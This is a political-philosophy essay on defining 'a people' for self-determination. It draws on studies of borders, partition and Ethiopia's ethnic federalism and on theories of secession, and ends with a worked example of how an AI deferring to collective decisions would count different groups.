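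The first measure can also mislead. It counts 100% of Rwandans as members of split groups because Hutu, Tutsi and Twa also live in Burundi. But Rwanda and Burundi chose to become independent separately, so the border between them hardly fits the study's definition of an artificial border.

Neither study shows that an unsplit group would do better with its own state. Both compare split groups with unsplit ones, and most of Africa's unsplit groups, like the split groups, share a state with several others. Moving a border today could also have different effects from drawing it elsewhere in 1885, because people have since built roads and towns and formed families around the existing border.

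### How Europe's borders came to match its groups

European borders have moved often enough for researchers to compare what happened before and after a change. The political scientist Lars-Erik Cederman's group at ETH Zürich has digitised historical maps of states and ethnic settlement. Using data from 1816 onwards, Cederman, Pengl and colleagues (2025) found that groups were more likely to rebel if a border divided them and they had no share in government. Divided groups that governed on only one side of the border were more likely to claim territory from the neighbouring state and to start military disputes with it.

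Groups also seem to react to what they have lost. In *Redemption through Rebellion*, Cederman, Rüegger and Schvitz (2022) linked civil war to how scattered a group is across states, and expected violence to be especially likely among groups that had become more scattered. Their 2019 draft reports support for the argument even after accounting for exclusion from government. In *Future Is History*, Cederman and colleagues (2024) found more rebellion among European groups that could plausibly claim past self-rule or unity. They concede that this evidence is correlational. A group with a famous lost kingdom may differ from its neighbours in other ways, and nationalists choose which parts of the past to remember.

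Europe's borders moved towards ethnic lines. *Shaping States into Nations* (Müller-Crepon, Schvitz and Cederman, 2025) represents the continent as a grid of points and tests whether an ethnic boundary between neighbouring points made a state border between them more likely. It finds that ethnic boundaries did have this effect, and that secession was an important reason. According to the summary of the paper's data, borders in Asia changed in a similar way, but those in Africa and the Americas did not. We would expect this difference if the rule of inherited borders had some effect in Africa and the Americas.

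These results and the decades of peace in much of Europe are not enough to recommend ethnic borders, because governments also changed the population to fit the borders. Müller-Crepon, Schvitz and Cederman (2024), in *"Right-Peopling" the State*, estimate that ethnic cleansing since 1886 made European states more homogeneous by almost as much as border changes did. The minorities most at risk, especially during wars between states, were those whose kin ruled another state and those that had lost their political independence. These groups often have the best ethnocultural case for redrawing a border, so making such a claim, or having a neighbouring state make it for them, could be dangerous.

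Cederman, Girardin and colleagues (2025) bring much of this work together in *Nationalism and the Transformation of the State*, arguing that a mismatch between states and nations has raised the risk of armed conflict since the French Revolution. In an essay on the book, published in *Understanding Contemporary Conflict*, Cederman, Girardin and Müller-Crepon (2025) consider it far safer in most cases to share power within existing borders than to redraw them. They write that partition sometimes reduces ethnic domination but more often creates new grievances, because ethnic groups rarely live completely apart.

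Using worldwide data from 1946 to 2023, Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues found in *The Return of Nationalist Geopolitics* (2026) that a trend towards including ethnic groups in government reversed in the early 2010s.

### New borders on old lines

Carter and Goemans (2011), in *The Making of the Territorial Order*, studied the new international borders that secession, partition and force produced in the twentieth century. Most followed earlier administrative lines, and ethnic settlement or ease of defence had much less influence. Borders that followed earlier lines also led to fewer territorial disputes, and those disputes were much less likely to become military conflicts.

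The proposed explanation, which is close to the stability argument for uti possidetis, is that two governments can avoid a long negotiation by using a line they both already know. Officials, police and traders have usually organised their work around that line too.

This is probably the best evidence for the legal rule of inherited borders, but it has two limits. Governments on good terms may easily accept an old line, while those already at war are more likely to end up with a ceasefire line, so some of the later peace may come from the earlier relationship. The study also looks at conflict between states, whereas Croatia and Bosnia became independent within inherited borders and suffered terrible wars inside them.

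Carter and Goemans's result is compatible with the African finding. Most African borders are old colonial lines, and few African states have fought long wars over where they run. The extra violence that Michalopoulos and Papaioannou found was largely between governments and rebels. An inherited border can reduce the risk of war between two governments while raising the risk of violence for a group that lives on both sides.

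### Partition after civil war

Supporters of partition after an ethnic civil war argue that neither side will trust the other enough to disarm while they share a state. Sambanis (2000), in *Partition as a Solution to Ethnic War*, tested the argument on the civil wars since 1945 and found no reliable evidence that partition made a return to war less likely. Chapman and Roeder (2007), in *Partition as a Solution to Wars of Nationalism*, started from the same data and concluded that partition did make a return to war less likely.

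Chapman and Roeder disagree with Sambanis partly because they defined partition more narrowly. They counted only cases that produced separate sovereign states, each with diplomatic relations with at least one permanent member of the UN Security Council. Sambanis also counted many cases in which separatists controlled their territory without recognition.

| Arrangement after the war | Cases in Chapman and Roeder's list | How many Sambanis also called partitions | Example |
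| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate states | 7 | 6 | Pakistan and Bangladesh (1971) |
| Separation in practice, without agreed new states | 10 | 8 | Georgia and Abkhazia (1993) |
| Autonomy within the old state | 10 | 1 | Southern Sudan (1972) |

The second difference is the choice of wars. Chapman and Roeder dropped 44 conflicts that were not about a separate state, such as ideological wars, and after some further changes studied 72. They checked whether the same parties had returned to violence within two years. Peace lasted significantly more often with separate states than under a single undivided government. Neither autonomy nor unrecognised separation differed reliably from undivided government.

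Chapman and Roeder explain this through the institutions each settlement leaves behind. Autonomy gives separatist leaders schools, offices and money to continue the struggle, while the central government still claims their land, as it does after unrecognised separation. After a recognised partition, the old state tends to lose interest in the territory, as most Russian politicians did in the 1990s after brief talk of reclaiming parts of Ukraine and Kazakhstan. Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 and invasion of the rest of Ukraine in 2022 weaken this example.

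Both findings could be true, since more than half of the partitions in the table that Sambanis counted were separations that produced no agreed new state. Several of these separations later collapsed. Russia invaded Chechnya again in 1999, and in 2023 Azerbaijan retook the last of Nagorno-Karabakh and nearly all its Armenian inhabitants fled.

But seven partitions are too few to support much confidence. Peacekeepers were present in five of them, and peace held in four of those five (80%), compared with 64% of cases in countries that stayed whole and had peacekeepers. One more failure would have lowered the rate for partition to 60%. The seven partitions also followed exceptionally deadly wars in undemocratic countries. Chapman and Roeder controlled for both factors, but statistical adjustment cannot show how partition would have worked where nobody tried it.

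Two years is also a short time in which to see whether war resumes. Ethiopia and Eritrea, one of the seven partitions, went to war in 1998, seven years after their previous war ended, and India and Pakistan have fought repeatedly since 1948. Chapman and Roeder also tested a longer period, but with the same few partitions.

South Sudan became independent in 2011, and its civil war began in December 2013, just outside a two-year window after independence. Both sides were southern, so a study that looks only for renewed fighting between the original parties would not count this war, however long its window. By one estimate, the war had led to nearly 400,000 deaths by 2018.

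### Ethiopia's Article 39

None of these studies directly tests a definition of a people. Ethiopia comes closest, because its 1995 constitution adopted an ethnocultural definition and organised the state around it. Article 8 gives sovereignty to the country's "nations, nationalities and peoples", and Article 39 defines all three as a group whose members largely share "a common culture or similar customs", can understand one another's language, believe in common or related identities and have "a common psychological make-up". The group must also inhabit an identifiable, "predominantly contiguous territory".

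The psychological wording in Ethiopia's definition resembles Stalin's 1913 definition of a nation, which had influenced the country's student radicals in the 1960s and 1970s. The Ethiopian drafters required every feature on their list, whereas UNESCO's experts asked for some or all of theirs. A scattered people like the Roma would therefore not qualify under the Ethiopian definition.

Every group that meets the definition has an "unconditional" right to self-determination, including secession. The procedure has three main steps:

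1. Two thirds of the group's legislative council vote to secede.
2. The federal government holds a referendum within three years.
3. If a majority votes in favour, the government transfers its powers to the council and the two sides divide their assets.

No group has left Ethiopia this way. Eritrea became independent in 1993, before the constitution existed.

Ethiopia's House of the Federation, whose members represent the recognised groups, interprets the constitution and rules on disputes about identity. In 2001 it allowed the Silte, whom officials had classed as part of the Gurage, to vote on whether they were a separate people. Almost all of them voted that they were. The definition of a people consists mostly of shared features, but a vote decided whether the Silte were one.

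#### Sidama and the other new regions

Ethiopia's federation began with nine regions. Most were named after their main ethnic group, but the southern region contained more than fifty groups. Article 47 of the constitution let any of these groups demand its own region within Ethiopia and required a referendum within a year of the request.

The Sidama, one of Ethiopia's larger peoples, formally requested their own region in July 2018. The authorities missed the deadline for holding a referendum, and in July 2019 activists tried to declare the region themselves. Dozens of people died when security forces fired on crowds and when mobs attacked members of other ethnic groups. In the referendum that November, 98.5% of voters chose a separate region, which came into being in June 2020.

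Although the Sidama claim was ethnic, the electorate was territorial, so residents from other groups could also register. Many of them lived in Hawassa, where only about half of the inhabitants were Sidama in the 2007 census. The city had been the capital of the whole southern region and passed to the Sidama region.

Other groups also wanted their own regions, but in practice the "unconditional" right depended heavily on what the federal government would accept. The Wolayta council asked for a region in December 2018, but the federal government preferred to group several peoples together. In August 2020 security forces arrested Wolayta leaders and killed more than a dozen people in the protests that followed. Three multi-ethnic regions replaced the rest of the old southern region between 2021 and 2023, and the Wolayta became part of one of them.

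#### Minorities inside ethnic regions

Millions of Ethiopians live in a region that another ethnic group dominates. The constitution of Benishangul-Gumuz, in the west, names five indigenous peoples as the region's owners. Amhara and Oromo residents, about a third of the population in 2007, are not among them. In the small region of Harari, Oromo residents were a majority and the Harari were about 9% of the population, but 14 of the 36 council seats were reserved for the Harari. Hararis who lived elsewhere in Ethiopia could also vote for those seats.

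Some of these minorities have suffered mass violence. In December 2020 gunmen killed more than a hundred people in a village in Benishangul-Gumuz. Survivors told Amnesty International that Gumuz attackers had targeted the homes of Amhara, Oromo and Shinasha. The Shinasha's official status as one of the five owner peoples did not protect them. Armed men have also killed hundreds of Amhara in western Oromia.

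Borders between Ethiopia's regions became another cause of conflict. In 2004 the government held votes in more than 400 localities to settle the border between the Oromia and Somali regions, but fighting there displaced around a million people in 2017 and 2018. Violence between the Gedeo and the Guji Oromo, further west, displaced nearly a million more in 2018. That year Ethiopia had more new displacement from conflict than any other country, according to the Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre.

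#### How much the definition explains

Critics of the definition argue that it made ethnicity the basis for owning land and holding office. Once a district belongs to a people, a farmer whose grandparents came from elsewhere can look like an intruder, and local politicians gain by showing that their group is the majority. Western Tigray is the clearest example. The Ethiopian government that took power in 1991 assigned the area to Tigray, largely because of the language spoken there, and Amhara activists never accepted this. When war broke out in Tigray in November 2020, Amhara forces seized the area and drove out hundreds of thousands of Tigrayans.

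The Tigray war grew out of a struggle between Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed and the Tigrayan party that had dominated the previous government, not out of a dispute over Article 39. The federal authorities postponed the 2020 election, Tigray held a regional election anyway, and each side then called the other illegitimate. Eritrea's army joined the federal side for separate reasons.

The timing also counts against a simple explanation. Ethnic movements from Eritrea, Tigray and Oromia had already fought a centralised military government that recognised no right to secede. Their victory in 1991 helped to produce the constitution, so ethnic politics was a cause of the definition as well as an effect. For more than twenty years after 1995, one ruling coalition controlled every region. It used considerable repression, and local conflicts continued. The worst displacement came only when the coalition's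 control weakened around 2017, while the definition stayed the same.

India redrew its states along linguistic lines from 1956. It has had serious regional violence, but the reform has not led to anything on the scale of Ethiopia's Tigray war. Its constitution is written in the name of one people of India and gives no state a right to secede. India and Ethiopia differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of those clauses, but India shows that a country can give language groups their own regions without a war like Tigray's.

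The Ethiopian definition probably explains who became a target and which districts people fought over better than it explains why large-scale fighting began. But if armed men use such a definition to decide which of their neighbours don't belong, it can make a political crisis much deadlier, even if it did not cause the crisis.

### From average effects to a single people

The evidence supports the territorial definition mainly for borders between states. Governments fight less over established borders, and moving those borders tends to create new minorities. The evidence does not support a government that calls everyone in its territory one people but excludes some groups from power, since excluded groups rebel more often.

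The findings on divided and excluded groups are a good reason to take such groups seriously as political units, as the ethnocultural definition does. They support giving these groups a share in government, easier contact across borders and, in some cases, regional self-rule, but they are a much weaker argument for giving every group its own territory. Ethiopia suggests that ethnic territories become more dangerous when belonging to a region's people affects who can live there safely, so the rights of residents from other groups are especially important.

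Even a sound average may be a poor guide to what will happen to a particular group. If the African estimate is right, about eight in every hundred split homelands had violence that they would otherwise have avoided. For most of the rest, the split made no difference to whether violence occurred. Borders divide both the Diola and the Ewe, but the Ewe of Ghana and Togo have had no war comparable to the one in southern Senegal. Advice to either group would have to depend on how its governments treat it, whether a neighbouring state would arm it, who else lives on its land and what its members want.

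Chapman and Roeder found no case of partition after civil war in a country that had been democratic beforehand, so their results cannot predict what would happen if Quebec or Scotland became independent. Their study also leaves out the peaceful separation of the Czechs and Slovaks because it did not follow a civil war.

Averages are more useful for choosing a general rule than for judging a single case. A strong presumption against redrawing borders might reduce the number of wars overall and still have been wrong for the Bengalis of East Pakistan in 1971, when the Pakistani army was already killing them.

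## Peoples defined by cooperation, choice or injustice

In 1956 the British constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings, who had advised several new Asian states on their constitutions, raised the boundary problem as an objection to Woodrow Wilson's doctrine of self-determination. He wrote that letting the people decide sounded reasonable but was in fact ridiculous, because "the people cannot decide until somebody decides who are the people".

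The political theorist Frederick Whelan turned this into a general argument in 1983 and gave the problem its name. Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, quotes Whelan's central claim that democracy is a method for making group decisions, so it "cannot be brought to bear on" the earlier question of who is in the group. A vote on who should vote would itself need an electorate, and so would any vote to choose that electorate.

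*Democracy for the 21th Century* (2015) gives Northern Ireland as an example. In the 1918 general election, Sinn Féin, which wanted an Irish republic, won 73 of Ireland's 105 seats. Unionists won most of the seats in the six north-eastern counties, but nationalists were the majority in two of the six. The result therefore depended on whether one counted Ireland as a whole, the six counties together or each county separately. Northern Ireland and the Republic voted separately on the 1998 peace agreement, an arrangement that politicians had to choose beforehand.

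The problem affects both main definitions of a people. Under the territorial definition, a border determines who can vote, but the residents seldom chose it. Under the ethnocultural definition, somebody has to decide who belongs to the culture. For example, before Ethiopia could let the Silte vote on whether they were a people, somebody had to decide who could vote as a Silte.

### Everyone whom a decision affects

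Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, tried to stop the regress with a rule that nobody has to vote on. Under this rule, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, explains that the rule is appealing because people without a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives are subject to forces they can barely control.

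Only residents of Scotland could vote in its independence referendum of September 2014. The rule would have given the rest of the United Kingdom a vote too. The University of Edinburgh's *Does Scotland have the right to secede?* points out that independence would have affected the rest of the country militarily, economically and, for many people, emotionally. Oberman adds in *Kieran Oberman urges us to think ‘what is best for everyone affected’* that only one of Scotland's 59 members of parliament was a Conservative, so British politics would probably have moved to the right without them. Scotland had about 8% of the UK's population, so under the rule the other 92% would have decided the matter.

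The usual objection is that the electorate would change with every question. The English and Welsh would vote on Scottish independence, Norwegian crews on Scottish fishing limits, and much of Europe on the nuclear submarines at Faslane. Song argues that such shifting electorates could not sustain political equality or the solidarity that helps people deliberate together. Voters would also find it hard to hold any representative to account.

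Goodin's own version avoids the shifting. Nobody knows in advance which options voters will consider or whom the outcome will affect, so Goodin would include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which is nearly everyone in the world. No people could then decide anything for itself, because the whole world would vote on everything. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* calls Goodin's version the only coherent reading of the principle but concludes that it cannot draw boundaries, which was the principle's purpose.

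People affected by a decision may be entitled to consideration or compensation but not to a vote. In *The Scottish independence referendum need not include the rest of the UK*, Saunders (2013) accepts that independence would have serious effects elsewhere but concludes that a vote confined to Scotland could be legitimate.

Song argues that the electorate should be the population of a territorial state. Whelan's regress arises only if democracy is purely a procedure, and Song thinks it also includes values, above all political equality. States protect equal rights, are the main place where solidarity develops, and link representatives clearly to constituents. This is a better reason for a territorial unit than a colonial governor's decree. But an independent Scotland could do all of this as well as the United Kingdom does, so the argument supports stable territories but gives no reason to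 prefer one of these two states to the other.

### The choice of a regional majority

Another approach is to let any region decide for itself. Harry Beran defended this in 1984 in one of the earlier articles on secession. Spijkers notes that the article called secession a "forgotten problem of political philosophy". Beran argued that liberals want political relations to be as voluntary as possible, so a state should let a region leave if most of the region's residents want to. He would determine the region's borders through repeated votes. The separatists name an area, and its residents vote. If they choose to leave, any part of the area that disagrees can vote again, until the remaining pieces are too small to govern themselves or would be surrounded by another state.

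On this view, a people is everyone who lives in a region where most residents want their own state. They need not share a language, history or grievance. Christopher Wellman's version is the best known today, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Secession* describes it in detail. Wellman requires a majority vote, a seceding group that is willing and able to run a well-functioning state, and a remaining state that can still function.

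Wellman argues that a state may rule a territory because somebody has to keep order and protect rights there. If a region could do this for itself, and the rest of the country could manage without it, the state no longer needs to rule the region for that purpose. Wellman compares the state to a parent, whose authority over a child is legitimate but ends when the child grows up.

Scotland would easily have met the last two conditions in 2014, but it failed the first, since 55% voted against independence. Beran's procedure might still have allowed part of Scotland to secede. Majorities in four of the 32 council areas voted in favour, and three of these (Glasgow, West Dunbartonshire and North Lanarkshire) adjoin one another and together have about a million inhabitants, more than Luxembourg or Iceland. If Scotland as a whole had voted to leave, Orkney and Shetland, which voted against by roughly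 two to one, could have asked to remain in the United Kingdom.

Critics fear that this would divide states into ever smaller pieces. Wellman replies that small groups with few resources can rarely run a state. His reply limits the splitting and would probably rule out Dundee, the fourth council area, but it is not a reason to count the votes across Scotland rather than in the Glasgow area or the whole United Kingdom.

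A rich region could also leave to avoid supporting poorer ones, as critics say of Catalonia. Wellman answers that rich spouses may divorce poor ones but still owe them support. But a court can enforce a divorce settlement, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that no comparable body could make an independent Catalonia keep paying Spain.

The deeper objection is that the territory belongs to all the state's citizens, even if a majority has good reason to want a different government. Catala (2015), in *Secession and Annexation*, concedes that theories based on choice have not justified the claim to territory well. To justify it, Catala starts from annexation. Most people think it would be wrong for one state to annex another, and Catala argues that the reasons for this, which concern self-determination, also support secession. This explains why foreigners may not take over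 a region against its residents' will, but it does less to show that the residents may exclude fellow citizens who were already entitled to live and vote there.

Votes can also be abused. In March 2014 Russia held a vote in Crimea, weeks after its troops took control of the peninsula, and announced that 97% of voters had chosen to join Russia. In *The Virtues of Bright Lines*, Roth sees the Ukrainian crises as a warning against letting ethnic, historical or "democratic" considerations weaken the protection of a state's territory. A defender of regional choice can reject a vote held under occupation, but someone must then judge which votes are genuine.

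### Land that a state took wrongly

Lea Brilmayer argued in a 1991 article that secessionist claims depend mainly on title to land, and little on whether the secessionists are a distinct people. Under the conventional view, as described in *Secession And The Two Types Of Territorial Claims* (Brilmayer, 2015), would-be secessionists are entitled to a state if they are a people sufficiently distinct from the rest of the population. The 1991 article reasons that people who merely withdraw their consent to a government can emigrate, whereas secessionists want to take land with them. They therefore need to show that the state has no good title to that land, normally by showing that it took the land wrongfully. In this argument, culture matters mainly because it helps to identify who lost the land.

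The Baltic states are the clearest example. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were independent until the Soviet Union annexed them in 1940, and they restored their independence in 1991. Nobody had to decide whether Estonians were culturally distinct enough from Russians to be entitled to it.

Scotland has a weak claim under this test, because its own parliament agreed to the union with England in 1707. Many Scots opposed the union at the time and some of the politicians who voted for it received money, but that falls well short of conquest. Catalonia has a stronger claim, because the king's army took Barcelona in 1714 and the crown then abolished the Catalan institutions of government.

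The best objection to Brilmayer is that nearly every border depends on some old wrong. Allen Buchanan, who defends remedial secession, calls this the problem of a moral statute of limitations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Territorial Rights and Territorial Justice* describes a lasting disagreement about it. Followers of John Locke tend to think that descendants inherit rights to stolen land, while others think such rights fade as the interests behind them change. Brilmayer would weigh the circumstances, including how recent the wrong was, whether the group has kept its claim alive and who has settled on the land since. This approach is sensible, but it will not settle a close case, and both sides in a territorial dispute can usually choose a starting date that supports their claim.

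The baseline date can determine who belongs to the people as well as who owns the land. In 1992 Estonia used a baseline of 1940 rather than 1991, so it treated its pre-war citizens and their descendants as citizens and required most Soviet-era settlers and their children to apply for naturalisation. About a third of residents therefore could not vote in that year's parliamentary election.

### Secession as a remedy

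Buchanan's version of remedial secession goes beyond land to other serious wrongs and treats secession, like revolution, as a last resort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three kinds of injustice that Buchanan accepts:

1. The state commits genocide or other large-scale violations of basic human rights.
2. The state unjustly annexed the group's territory.
3. The state persistently breaks agreements that gave the group autonomy.

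Buchanan defends this remedy partly by appealing to incentives. Governments have a reason to treat their minorities well if only unjust states risk losing territory. But if any regional majority could secede, a government would have a reason to avoid creating regional parliaments that could organise a vote to do so.

The theory does not need a definition of a people, because any group that suffers enough can qualify. In practice it often applies to ethnocultural groups, since governments tend to choose whom they persecute by ethnicity or religion. The persecutor's classification then determines who has the claim, and the persecuted group may not match the population of the territory. East Pakistan, for example, was also home to many Urdu-speaking Biharis, a large number of whom sided with Pakistan in 1971 and suffered reprisals when Bangladesh broke away.

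Scotland has no unilateral right to secede under Buchanan's theory. The UK government does not persecute the Scots, and it agreed with the Scottish government to hold the 2014 independence referendum. In 2022 the UK Supreme Court held that the Scottish Parliament could not legislate for another referendum without Westminster's consent, but that restriction does not fall under any of the theory's three grounds. If Westminster abolished the Scottish Parliament against Scotland's wishes, the third ground might apply.

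Norway is the most awkward case for Buchanan's theory. In 1905 its voters endorsed leaving the union with Sweden by 368,208 to 184. They had suffered no grave injustice, and the separation was peaceful. Buchanan can reply that the theory covers only unilateral secession and that Sweden eventually agreed, but the Norwegian parliament had already declared the union over, and it seems excessive to say that Sweden could rightly have refused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Buchanan's theory suits places such as Yugoslavia, where secession was likely to cause mass violence, while Wellman's suits low-risk cases such as Norway, Quebec and Scotland. I find this convincing as a guide to when a region should be free to leave, though it does not help to identify the region.

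On Buchanan's theory, a state is entitled to its territory because it provides justice there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this shows why people need a just government but not why they need a particular one. The theory also makes it hard to explain why colonialism was wrong. If only just states have rights over territory, and nineteenth-century Morocco did not respect human rights, then France violated no territorial right of Morocco's by colonising it.

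### A record of governing together

Anna Stilz and Margaret Moore try to explain that wrong by starting with the people who live in a place and what they have done together. Stilz set out her view in *Territorial Sovereignty* (2019) and summarised it in an interview with Morales-Gálvez (2021), in *Territoriality, Sovereignty and Secession*. In her view, a state may rule a territory if its residents are there rightfully, if it protects their basic rights, and if it reflects their shared will to be governed together. A people is therefore a group whose members are willing to cooperate politically, even if they speak several languages, as the Swiss do.

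The argument depends on the idea of alienation. Everyone has to live under some government, because people owe their neighbours enforceable rights and public order. Being ruled is compatible with freedom if the people who are ruled accept the institutions as theirs, even when they lose a vote. A minority that rejects the whole arrangement is in a different position, because others impose their decisions on it permanently. Stilz thinks that such a minority has a claim to govern itself under three conditions:

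1. Over a significant period, its members have been unable to affirm their participation in the state.
2. They have representative practices of political cooperation, based in a territory, that they can affirm more willingly.
3. They are able to build at least minimally just institutions on those practices.

These conditions exclude socialists who live scattered across a capitalist country, however alienated they feel, because nobody can enforce property law or plan roads house by house. This gives Stilz a reason for territorial units that does not depend on who drew the borders.

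Scotland clearly meets the second and third conditions. It has kept its own courts and established church since 1707, and has had its own parliament since 1999. Whether it meets the first is doubtful, because most voters chose the union in 2014. Even a narrow majority for independence would probably not have been enough, since Stilz thinks a divided region usually calls for federalism, which gives both sides part of what they want. She would require a clear proposal, especially high turnout, and either a supermajority or repeated majorities before any negotiations on secession. The 85% turnout in 2014 would presumably have been high enough. Norway in 1905 comes close to the "near-ideal" case in which Stilz recognises a moral right to secede even when there has been no injustice.

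The most serious objection is that a group may lack institutions because the state has suppressed them. A government could then defeat a minority's claim by banning its parties and arresting its leaders. Stilz's partial answer is that groups can identify themselves by forming representative bodies, without official recognition. She also wants international penalties for governments that persistently refuse autonomy without a good reason. Her proposals help a minority whose representatives can meet in public or in exile, but not one that the state has prevented from organising at all.

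Moore's 2015 book, *A Political Theory of Territory*, gives more weight to how a group sees itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moore's peoples share a political identity, are willing and able to govern a territory, have a history of cooperating, and occupy their land justly. Other considerations can outweigh their claim to govern themselves.

The two theories also differ over who has a right to a place. Stilz argues that individuals have this right because their homes, work and plans depend on living there. Moore thinks groups can have it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on territory, which Moore wrote, uses the Navajo to illustrate the difference. Stilz can say that the United States wronged each Navajo it expelled, but it is less clear how their separate life plans add up to a right to return to one shared homeland. Moore can point to the group's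 homeland, though she concedes that her principle identifies only heartlands, not exact borders.

The Scots are a people by Moore's standard, but the British probably are too. In the 2011 census, 62% of Scotland's residents identified as Scottish only, and 18% as both Scottish and British. Three years later 45% of voters chose independence, so many people who felt only Scottish must have either not voted or voted to remain in the United Kingdom. Identity alone does not show which political community should decide on independence. Moore replies that overlapping peoples should share power where no border can separate them. This works well for everyday government, as with Scotland's parliament, but it is less useful in a dispute over independence, because Scotland cannot be both inside and outside the United Kingdom.

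### Ethnic groups and inherited territories

Unlike Margalit and Raz, who do so indirectly, Stilz and Moore do not base a group's political rights on its culture. Their theories still cover many ethnocultural groups, because people who share a language and customs have often governed themselves or at least built councils and parties. Stilz treats indigenous peoples as a leading example, and would extend the autonomy recognised in the UN's 2007 declaration on their rights to other minorities that meet her conditions. A region whose residents share institutions but no culture could also qualify, but a language group with no political organisation would not.

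Like Miller's theory, these theories can justify treating the inhabitants of some former colonies as one people. Stilz and Moore have a reason to do so for Burkina Faso if its inhabitants now accept their shared state as theirs. This reason grows stronger over time but can weaken if a government excludes part of the population. It was weak for many colonies at independence, when the inhabitants had obeyed the same governor but had hardly governed together.

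### What each conception takes as given

In the invented colony, the northerners want to join the neighbouring state. If that state is willing to accept them, each conception lets them decide separately from the rest of the colony, but the conditions differ. Applying any of the conceptions also requires information that the conception itself cannot provide.

| Conception | When the northerners may decide alone | What somebody has to settle first |
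| --- | --- | --- |
| Regional choice | Most residents of the north want to leave, and both resulting states can function | The edges of the region that votes |
| Land wrongly taken | The new state inherited land that the colonial power had seized from them | The date at which ownership was rightful |
| Remedy for injustice | The new state persecutes them or keeps breaking a promise of autonomy | How much injustice is enough, and which land the victims may take |
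| Shared institutions | They have long rejected the state and have representative bodies of their own | Whether their record of cooperation is long enough, and who lives there rightfully |
| Political identity | They see themselves as a political community and have acted as one | Who shares the identity, and where their heartland ends |

The voting region is the hardest thing to choose without using the territorial or ethnocultural definition. An organiser who wants to hold a vote in "the north" will probably use either an old district boundary or the area where people speak the northern language. Beran's repeated votes can correct a bad first choice of region, but the order of the votes and the size of the smallest unit still affect the result.

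A history of cooperation is easier to check, because parliaments, courts and tribal councils leave records. But much of that history reflects earlier decisions by the state. Scotland could organise its referendum in 2014 partly because Westminster had given it a parliament fifteen years earlier. Northern England had no comparable body to make a claim, because only the north-east had voted on a regional assembly, and it rejected one in 2004.

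The baseline of rightful ownership matters even to theories that are not mainly about stolen land. Stilz notes in *Territory and Self-Determination* that theories of territory typically explain both why certain people may live and form institutions in a certain place and what entitles a state to govern them. A vote or a good record of government can establish only the state's right to govern.

Suppose the colonial power gave northern farms to coastal families, whose grandchildren now live there. Stilz does not require an unbroken history of just ownership, so the grandchildren could probably vote on the north's future. Wellman, in *Cosmopolitanism, occupancy and political self-determination*, doubts that the descendants of unjust occupants necessarily acquire such a say. If there are enough grandchildren, whether they can vote could decide the referendum.

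## Whom an AI would count and leave out under each definition

Suppose an AI has to respect whatever the north of the invented colony decides. Before it can find out what the north wants, it has to know whether the coastal settlers' grandchildren count as northerners. Deference is an AI's practice of leaving a decision to the people or group entitled to make it, even when the AI would have chosen otherwise. With one person, this can be as simple as asking. With peoples, it takes five steps:

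1. List the collectives whose decisions count.
2. Assign each person to one or more of them.
3. Decide which questions belong to each collective.
4. Find out what each collective has decided.
5. Settle cases where two collectives claim the same question or the same person.

### What each definition settles

The territorial definition largely determines which collectives to list and who belongs to each. The UN has 193 member states and 17 territories on its list of colonies, so an AI could start with 210 names. It would still have to take a position on places such as Kosovo, Taiwan and Gibraltar. The ethnocultural definition describes the kind of group that qualifies but doesn't provide a list of groups. The study of Africa's split groups counted 825 groups on that continent alone.

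Nearly everyone lives in some territory, and most states keep registers of their residents. An AI using the territorial definition would mainly have to decide whether to count residents or citizens. Under the ethnocultural definition, it could classify people by language, ancestry, self-identification or recognition by other members, and these criteria can give different results for the same person.

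Neither definition determines which questions each collective should decide. A state's constitution usually divides powers between levels of government, so an AI that counts by territory can follow that division. Margalit and Raz's argument supports the view that cultural groups have a strong interest in schools and language, but it offers little guidance on who should decide about a power station.

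Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, apply social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine people's preferences into one decision, to this problem. They identify many points in the development of an AI system where the public could have a say, starting with whether to use AI for a given purpose. They include everyone affected, and accept that some groups' preferences may deserve more weight at some points than at others. They want those weights settled democratically, perhaps by a council with expert advisers. But somebody has to choose the council, which raises the boundary problem again.

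An AI can look at elections and laws to find out what the people of a territory have decided, although a dictator's decree may not express what they want. Few ethnic groups have comparable institutions, though the Sámi elect parliaments in Norway, Sweden and Finland. For groups without such institutions, an AI might rely on opinion surveys or its own predictions.

Overlaps between territories are fairly rare because states mostly agree on their borders, but ethnic groups often overlap because members of different groups live in the same towns and marry one another.

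### An invented state with three groups

In a hypothetical state of 10 million inhabitants, 7 million belong to group A, 2 million to group B and 0.6 million to group C, while 0.4 million are of mixed descent. One province has 2 million inhabitants, of whom 1.6 million belong to group B and 0.4 million to group A.

An AI has to find out whether it may teach the country's children. Group A is 90% in favour, group B is 80% against, and group C and the people of mixed descent are evenly split. To keep the arithmetic simple, everyone counts as a voter, each group's opinions are the same inside and outside the province, and no family can opt out of the decision that applies to it.

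If the state decides as a whole, the AI teaches everywhere, because 7.2 million people are in favor and 2.8 million are against. That includes the province, where two thirds of the inhabitants object.

If the province decides for itself, it votes 1.32 million to 0.68 million against AI teachers and keeps them out of its schools. The rest of the state votes 6.52 million to 1.48 million in favour and gets them.

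If each ethnic group decides for its own children, the AI teaches group A's children but not group B's, wherever they live. Group C has no majority, and people of mixed descent have no obvious group to vote with.

The table shows how many people, in millions, have to live with a decision they oppose.

| Who decides | A | B | C | Mixed descent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The whole state | 0.70 | 1.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.80 |
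| The province and the rest of the state, separately | 1.02 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.16 |
| Each ethnic group | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 to 0.20 | 1.40 to 1.60 |

Letting the province decide helps group B overall, but not all of its members. The 0.32 million B outside the province who object to AI teachers still get them, and the 0.32 million B inside who want them go without. So do the 0.36 million A in the province who want them and were on the winning side when the whole state decided. Letting each ethnic group decide gives those A the AI teachers they want and spares the B outside the province who object to them. But it requires two kinds of schooling in the same towns and leaves 0.4 million B unable to have the AI teachers their A neighbours have.

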